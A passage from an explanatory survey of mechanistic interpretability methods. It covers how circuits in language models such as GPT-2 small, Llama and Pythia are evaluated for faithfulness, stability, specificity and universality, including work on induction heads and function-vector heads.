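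*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the worst cases by ranking pairs of inputs by how far the circuit's output is from the model's. In one task, the model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. For one function the answer was "node", which the model ranked first by a clear margin. The circuit ranked "file" first, "line" second and "node" third. The values for the ablated parts came from the other input in the pair, whose function has arguments named "file" and "line". Information from the ablated parts therefore seems to have reached the output and outweighed the circuit's contribution, which should not happen if those parts are irrelevant to the task.

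Other bad cases are milder. In a second task, the model has to complete an end year so that it is later than the start year, as in "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16". This prompt is among the circuit's worst cases, but the model and the circuit both rank "95" first and differ mainly in which years they rank next. A researcher should therefore read the worst cases and not just count them. Whether they matter depends on the claim. A circuit that fails on a few function names may still describe how the model usually finds the next argument, but it does not support a prediction about every function.

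### Formal tests of published circuits

Someone still has to decide whether figures such as 87% and 3.09 are close enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn such judgements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. These criteria resemble those of Wang and colleagues, but none of the tests requires a search through subsets of the circuit.

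A statistical test can show that a circuit is not equivalent to the model even when their average logit differences are close. If the two were equivalent, each should have the larger logit difference on about half of the sentences. Suppose the model has the larger one on 65 of 100. Two equivalent systems would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.4% of the time, so the researcher can reject equivalence. With enough sentences, the test will also reject a circuit whose shortfall is too small to matter, so it needs a margin for acceptable differences.

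Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which people had written into a model's weights, had the ideal properties, while the circuits that researchers had discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The synthetic results are useful mainly as a check on the tests, because they show that a circuit can pass when it really is the mechanism. This makes it harder to blame the mixed results for the discovered circuits on unreasonable standards, though a trained network may not contain any small set of parts as cleanly separate as those in a programmed one.

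### Consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still explain little about the task, for example because the model may need the same components for everything it does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore adds two criteria. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of the same components are important on each example of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

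They studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and took the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the parts that occur in at least half of the $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

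$$\text{reuse} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they zero-ablated a circuit and recorded the fall in accuracy. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit does no more damage than ablating another task's.

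Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single MLP neurons. They also estimated importance in two ways, with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
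| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but not specific, and the circuits of neurons are the reverse. Both kinds usually matter for the task. Li and Subramani checked this with a control, since removing a tenth of a model is likely to do some damage whichever tenth it is. They ablated a random set with the same number of heads, blocks or neurons from outside the circuit, and calculated

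$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If the intact model gets 90% right, and accuracy falls to 70% after ablating the random set and 10% after ablating the circuit, necessity is (70 − 10)/90, or 67%. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks at both levels. The exceptions were Boolean logic at both levels and IOI at the neuron level. Ablating the neurons for IOI did not change IOI accuracy, as one might expect if the task depends mostly on attention heads.

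The lack of specificity comes from overlap between the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended 7.9 times as strongly to the marker that begins the text as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern in heads that have no role in processing the current input. Components that belonged to only one of two circuits were mostly not specific either. Addition was an exception, because ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in the other task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

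A small gap doesn't always mean that two tasks depend on a circuit equally. If ablating either circuit leaves the model unable to do anything, accuracy falls to its minimum in both cases and the gap is close to zero, even if the circuits contain parts that only one task needs. This seems a real possibility when the ablation removes many MLP blocks. However, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with mean ablation, which is usually less disruptive, and reached the same conclusions.

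These results also don't directly test Wang and colleagues' circuit, which contains no MLP blocks, whereas the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. But the problem extends to attention heads. Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects had 78% of their attention heads in common. Its researchers took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. They may be right, but without a comparison to unrelated tasks, the shared heads could equally be ones that the model needs for almost any text.

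In Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, SAE features behaved almost exactly like neurons rather than offering a good compromise between neurons and blocks. The features' average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they were only slightly more consistent.

### Comparing with a randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a more serious form of the same problem. For example, automatic descriptions of SAE features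 and nonlinear alignment maps can give good results even on networks with random weights.

The paper's first remedy is to run the complete method, including any search, on $B$ copies of the network with randomised weights. Each copy gives a null score, the score the method achieves when there is no learned mechanism to find. The p-value for the trained network is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores at least as high as the trained network's}\}}{B + 1}.$$

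The formula follows from ranking the networks by score. If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks. It would therefore come first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 copies this is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Suppose a search finds a circuit that reproduces 87% of a trained model's preferences, and the same search on 20 randomised copies finds circuits that reproduce between 20% and 60% of each copy's arbitrary preferences. No copy scores as high as the trained model, so $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy had reached 90%, $p$ would be 2/21, or 0.095, and the 87% would be weaker evidence that the circuit reflects something the model learned. Measuring the original circuit on each copy, instead of repeating the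 search, would make the test too easy to pass, because the search could adapt that circuit to the trained model but not to the copies.

Besides randomising all the weights, the researcher can also reinitialise a single block to see whether the result depends on what that block learned, or use a partly trained version of the model to see whether it depends on later training. Many such controls need no retraining, and some need only one extra run of the model.

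*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this a low bar. The test can show that a score reflects something about the trained network, but if the network has two sufficient circuits, like $C_1$ and $C_2$ above, either would score highly. The paper regards this kind of redundancy as the main problem for ablation methods, and more random copies or prompts do not help. It recommends using a wider range of interventions and reporting all the explanations that those interventions cannot tell apart.

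### Certifying a claim about a circuit

All the scores above are estimates from a limited number of prompts. He et al., who used a matched pair of recurrent and feed-forward networks to show the limits of behavioural tests, also worked out how many interventions are needed to test a claim about a circuit. The claims have the form "some set of at most $k$ attention heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". He et al. test a set of heads with interchange interventions at the last position, using base and source sentences that differ only in which name is repeated. An intervention succeeds if the model then ranks the source's answer above the base's.

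The number of interventions depends on what He and colleagues call the information distance. In words, it is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false, assuming that the researcher divides the trials between the available experiments as well as possible. In symbols,

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

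Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\mathcal H$ is the set of mechanisms that make the claim false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average logarithm of how much more probable the true mechanism makes the outcome than the rival does. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data will establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, and is sure to accept this true one eventually, needs on average at least

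$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

For one set of heads with a true success rate $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, the closest false mechanism is one that succeeds exactly at rate $\tau$, so

$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

Take a threshold of 0.9, a true rate of 0.95 and an error level of 5%. Each success is 0.95/0.9 = 1.056 times as probable under the true rate as under the threshold, and each failure is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 times as probable. A success therefore adds 0.054 to the logarithm of the evidence, and a failure subtracts 0.693. On average, a trial adds

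$$0.95\times 0.0541 - 0.05\times 0.693 \approx 0.0167 .$$

The evidence has to reach odds of 20 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 3.00, so the researcher needs at least about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.92, each intervention adds only 0.00237 to the log odds on average, and the minimum rises to about 1,260. Close to the threshold, the number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

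According to He and colleagues, no pair of heads in GPT-2 small reaches a 90% success rate, and the best set of three succeeds 90.5% of the time. Certifying that set took a median of 93,916 interventions. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time, and 528 interventions were enough to certify it.

Researchers usually test the candidate sets on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set's average exceeds the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. False claims pass because a success rate near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points on 100 prompts, and among hundreds of candidate sets, one is quite likely to exceed the threshold by luck.

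The certificate from He and colleagues instead keeps a running score of the evidence for each candidate, like the product of 1.056s and 0.5s above, but without assuming the true rate in advance. A claim passes when the average score over all candidates reaches 20. If the claim is false, the average's expected value is at most 1 at every point, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore look at the results after each trial and stop at any time. In 3,600 tests on false claims about language models, no claim passed.

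He and colleagues also tried the method on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where they could not calculate the true success rates in advance. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot study estimated their success rates. They then recorded the claims and the predicted number of interventions before running the real test. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. All the certified sets exceeded their thresholds on a separate sample, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted 80% range. Because the 5% error level applies to each claim separately, a few of the 220 could be wrong, but the results on the separate sample make that unlikely.

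Such a certificate is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The three heads in GPT-2 small, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, are all S-Inhibition Heads. They can switch the model's answer, but they could not produce "Mary" without the Name Movers, which the experiment leaves in place. The certified set is therefore not a circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense, and the certificate does not test faithfulness or completeness. It also applies only to the kind of prompt He and colleagues sampled, which for GPT-2 small came from 12 templates.

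Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set instead of finding one that works. In the larger models, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions or somewhat more, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on the size of the smallest set were equal, which gives its exact size at the 90% threshold.

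## Checking whether repeated searches find the same mechanism

Researchers who search for a circuit usually score each connection by its average effect over a sample of sentences and keep the connections with the highest scores. Another sample would give slightly different averages and perhaps a different circuit. The circuit is therefore an estimate, and researchers can't tell from a single search how much it would change if they repeated the search.

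Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured these changes in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, the task of completing a year with a later one. Their main test was bootstrap resampling. From each dataset they made 100 new ones of the same size by drawing examples at random with replacement, so each new dataset contained only about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. They then repeated the whole search on each new dataset.

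On average, two of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561. If each circuit has 100 edges and they share $s$ of them, then

$$J = \frac{s}{200 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{200\,J}{1+J} = \frac{200 \times 0.561}{1.561} \approx 72 ,$$

so each circuit has 28 edges that the other lacks. This average combines very different results:

| Model | Task | Average Jaccard index | Inputs where circuit and model disagree |
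|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama | agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | agreement | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | IOI | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 21% |

For agreement in GPT-2 small, every search returned the same circuit. The Llama circuits for IOI were much less stable, but they also gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of inputs. They were probably tiny too, since the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned model, using seven different settings, had between 3 and 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 5/7, or 0.71. The IOI results for Llama may therefore reflect a failed search more than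 the model itself. The low overlap between the Greater-Than circuits is harder to dismiss, because those circuits agree with the model on 79% of inputs.

The circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues think this suggests that the general mechanism is fairly robust to such changes. However, the Llama circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on only about 15% of inputs in these two tests, compared with 66% under bootstrap resampling. The datasets seem to have differed in ways besides the intended changes, so these averages are weak evidence that rewording matters less than resampling.

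### Why small differences change the circuit

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on one input at a time. Across inputs, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. With EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

This would hardly matter to someone who only wanted an edge's average effect. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 inputs is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5% of the mean. But a search uses these averages to decide which edges to keep. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit has room for only one more. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the weaker edge will have the higher estimate in about 39% of samples. With 10,000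 inputs, that falls to about 0.2%.

More data can therefore remove this kind of instability, but not the effect of the researcher's choice of method. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. The two versions differed in how they combined scores across inputs and in what they substituted for ablated values. The circuits shared only three edges, yet their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

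The searches do leave out most of the same edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits they found used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, so more than 98% of the edges appeared in none of the circuits. The circuits varied in which of the 464 edges they included. About half of these edges occurred in at least a tenth of the circuits, but only a handful occurred in more than 80%.

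Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share about 89 edges to reach that threshold. The circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small would fail, with an index of 0.67. However, the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fail even if its most important edges recur every time and only the marginal ones change.

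### Making the scores less noisy

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to reduce the variation by improving the scores. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the steps between the source and base inputs, which gives each step the same weight, even if most of the change in an activation happens in one of them. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change that occurs in that step:

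$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K - a_0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation after step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output measure at that point.

The paper includes an example where this changes the ranking. In three equal steps, one activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3. The gradient is 1 in the first and last steps but 0 in the middle one, so the activation's true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second activation rises steadily by 3 in total with a gradient of 1/3 throughout, so its true effect is 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although patching the second changes the output more.

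Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this ranking right when the output is a plain sum of separate branches. The proof does not guarantee a better circuit in a transformer, where the branches also feed into one another and ablating thousands of edges together changes the activations used to compute the scores.

To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. They did this for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, searching each prompt template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The comparisons are in separate plots, with no overall figure for the improvement. CEAP's main advantage is that a second sample is more likely to return the same circuit, as its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

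### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even a search with no sampling noise might not have a unique answer. The following toy network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four neurons,

$$a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad c = x_1 + x_2, \quad d = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and answers 1 if $\tfrac12(a+b) + (\tfrac12 c - d)$ is greater than 1/4.

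| $x_1, x_2$ | From $a$ and $b$ | From $c$ and $d$ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons $a$ and $b$ compute whether either input is on without the other, while $c$ and $d$ compute whether at least one input is on but not both. Either pair always gives the right answer by itself, so the network contains two circuits that use different algorithms.

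In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks can have the same problem. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR perfectly.

They used two strategies. In one, they looked for every circuit, meaning a part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and then for every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to find groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's variables. Neither strategy gave a unique result. Many circuits computed XOR without errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.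 Each algorithm passed the interchange test perfectly in more than one place in the network.

A test of completeness would rule out some of these explanations, such as the circuit made of only $a$ and $b$ in the toy network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept several if each predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to change what a model does, but less so for someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs.

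In larger models, different searches may return different circuits for the same reason. But sampling noise and errors in the scores can also make the results differ, so a difference alone does not prove that this is the cause.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers can't enumerate every possible circuit in a language model, but they can test whether the circuits they find do different jobs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the copying task described earlier, which uses words from different frequency bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three samples from each of four frequency bands and three samples that mixed the bands in their natural proportions, which gave 75 circuits in total.

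The circuits for rare and common words differed, but most of the difference has nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, and two searches in the same condition overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Without the same-condition comparison, someone could easily have concluded that these models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

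Bayat Makou and colleagues then compared what the circuits do. They started with the connections that occurred in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. In the largest model, this core achieved only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. They added the connections specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose, both on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the same condition}} .$$

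If the added connections were specialised for rare words, they would help much less with common ones. In the largest model, they added 75.6 percentage points on the same condition and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random connections added only 1 point. The gain on the other conditions was therefore 97% of the gain on the same condition. Across the five models, this figure ranged from 81% to 97%.

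A looser core, containing the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the strict core's poor performance to redundancy. If several routes can do the same job, each search may keep a different one, so a core limited to connections found in every circuit would include none of them.

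Repeated searches on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet in all five models, circuits scored about as well on test data from another search as on data from their own, with ratios between the two scores of 0.990 to 1.017.

The same measure did find a difference in the control task, where copying and a memorised table used separate components. Transfer efficiency there was about zero (−5.6%), and a circuit for one rule was right only 57.7% of the time on the other, not much better than guessing between the two rules' answers.

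But the circuits for rare and common words are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two higher ones, while circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. The full model does well in every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. This explanation fits a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

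The connections specific to a band also helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this as a side effect of resample ablation, because the difference disappeared when they used zero ablation. Their explanation is persuasive for the 160-million-parameter model, where the added connections still raised accuracy under zero ablation by 12.7 points, both on their own band and on the others. In the three largest models, however, the connections raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band under zero ablation, so there was almost no gain to compare.

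They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test does not depend on any circuit, but they report it for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in each network. The state there may already contain the answer, in which case it could look the same however the model found that answer.

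ACDC kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so the circuits would not show whether two bands used the same connection at different positions. The experiments also cover only one family of models, and features inside a component might be specialised. The results are still strong evidence that two circuits can have little overlap without being different mechanisms.

For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that occur in at least two. If each search includes a connection independently with probability $p$, the connection passes with probability

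$$3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

A connection that a search finds 90% of the time passes the vote 97% of the time, and one that it finds 10% of the time passes 3% of the time. The vote therefore removes noise well, but it can hide a real alternative. If every search finds one of two complete routes, the vote keeps only the route found more often.

### Testing only the connections in the circuit

All the accuracies above come from ablating every connection outside the circuit. Many studies use a looser test, in which a component keeps all its outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. Suppose the only outgoing connection from head 5.5 in an IOI circuit goes to head 8.6. The looser test would also keep the connections from head 5.5 to every other later head and MLP block. In a circuit where most components have at least one outgoing connection, this restores much of the model.

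For the universal core in the largest Pythia model, the looser test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, from 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, it raised accuracy by 22 points. Someone who used only this test would have concluded that the core was nearly sufficient in the largest model, and would have had no reason to look for the redundant routes that the core leaves out.

Testing connections gave a lower score in the other study but a much higher one in the IOI experiments by Miller and colleagues, so the choice matters, but its effect can go in either direction.

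### New prompt formats

The frequency bands change the words in a prompt but not its structure, and changing the structure can have a larger effect. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from different templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Averaging over all the templates would mix the groups, so they searched each template separately. They concluded that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because a task can have countless templates.

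The results for word frequency show that a lack of overlap is not enough to support this conclusion, but Wu and colleagues also report a circuit that fails on another template. They found one circuit using "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another using "The teachers the parent". The circuits have 712 and 754 connections and share about 164. For the second prompt, the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one was 0.120 in the full model and 0.072 with the prompt's own circuit. With the circuit from the television prompt, it was −0.224, so the wrong form was more probable. The circuit from the second prompt worked better on the television prompt, giving a difference of 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

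A difference between these prompts may explain much of the failure. In "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with the last word, so the model does not need to move information about grammatical number between positions. In the television prompt, the verb has to agree with "senators", near the beginning, and only attention heads can bring that information forward. Both tasks are subject-verb agreement, but they require different steps from the network. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, which would probably separate these two.

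They also tested whether having very few nonzero weights might force a model to use one circuit for all templates, and it did not seem to. They compared a model with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million with an ordinary model that had a similar loss. When the models had to close a string in Python code with the right quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On a second programming task, the average was 0.39 in both models.

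For IOI, there is more evidence that a mechanism carries over to new formats. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that on its modified IOI prompts, GPT-2 small reuses all the components of the original circuit and only adds some input connections. It does so even on prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. The original researchers may therefore have found the right heads but described the heads' function too narrowly.

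This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who report that circuits also differ between IOI templates. But they compared individual connections in circuits for single prompts, and two circuits can contain the same heads yet share few connections. The same heads may also do different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which a Name Mover Head carries entirely different internal signals for different IOI templates while still moving the name.

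A researcher would therefore need to run several searches on each sentence format to learn whether the circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" also explains "At the store John, who had come with Mary, gave a drink to". The researcher would then test each circuit on both formats, keeping only the connections in that circuit. A circuit usually loses some accuracy on new sentences even in its own format. If it loses much more on the other format, the two formats probably depend on different connections. Otherwise, the circuits can be treated as versions of the same mechanism, even if they look different.

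## Checking whether other models share the mechanism

Head 9.6 moves the name "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small. There is no reason to expect head 9.6 of another model to do the same, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even in a second training run of the same architecture, a different head could move the name. To say anything about other models, a researcher has to describe the mechanism without head numbers, for example as "late heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence".

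*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis proposed in *Zoom In*. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. If the strong form is true, researchers can study a small model and apply the results to a large one. If only the weak form is true, they still have to examine each model, but they know roughly what to look for.

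Either form requires a standard for when two circuits count as the same. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), proposes five kinds of correspondence. The table shows each one applied to the Name Movers.

| Kind | What two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the effect on behaviour | disabling the heads lowers the score of "Mary" in both |
| Developmental | the time of appearance | the heads form after a similar amount of training |
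| Positional | the place in the network | layer 9 of 12 in one model, layer 18 of 24 in the other |
| Relational | the connections to other parts | S-Inhibition Heads steer the heads in both |
| Configurational | the weights | the heads' weights lie in corresponding regions of the space of possible weights |

Trott tried this on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs that differed only in their random seed developed such heads at very similar times. Timing was also similar across sizes, although larger models developed the heads earlier and faster. The heads' positions in the network were less consistent. Trott measured only attention, so these results do not show that the models use the heads in the same way.

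### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a universal mechanism. As in the IOI circuit, they depend on an earlier head that records the previous token at each position. In text of the form A B … A, the key at B therefore represents "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head's query represents "A", so the head attends to B and raises B's logit. This works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training.

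Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured it as

$$L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. To find induction heads in models too large to reverse-engineer, they looked for heads that attend and copy in this way on repeated sequences of random tokens.

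They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A value of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual token about $e^{0.4} = 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with one layer, which cannot combine two heads in this way, showed neither change.

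The models' errors changed as we would expect if they were copying earlier text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

As Olsson and colleagues point out, however, the models might have learned at this stage to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Each head received a trainable number $\alpha$ that mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

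$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at B can now contain information about A without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

They also ablated heads in finished models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They didn't ablate heads in their full-scale models, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational. Part of their case was that large models went through the same abrupt change as small ones. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they also found heads that copied random sequences and could also match translated words or abstract patterns. These examples make a broader role for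 induction heads plausible, but don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second version of the two-head mechanism in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head acts at the second A, where it attends to the first A and copies its position number. The induction head adds one to this number and attends to that position. The two versions have the same function, but the earlier head sends different information to a different position, so their functional correspondence is closer than their relational one.

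### Few-shot learning and function vectors

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, as when a model reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" and answers "slow". Olsson and colleagues distinguished this few-shot learning from their own measure, but later papers often treated induction heads as the main mechanism behind both.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a second candidate, function-vector heads. The outputs of these heads seem to represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers:

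1. average each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a^t$;
2. shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer shows what the task is;
3. replace the head's output with $\bar a^t$ and measure how much this helps the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. Adding the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy in most models.

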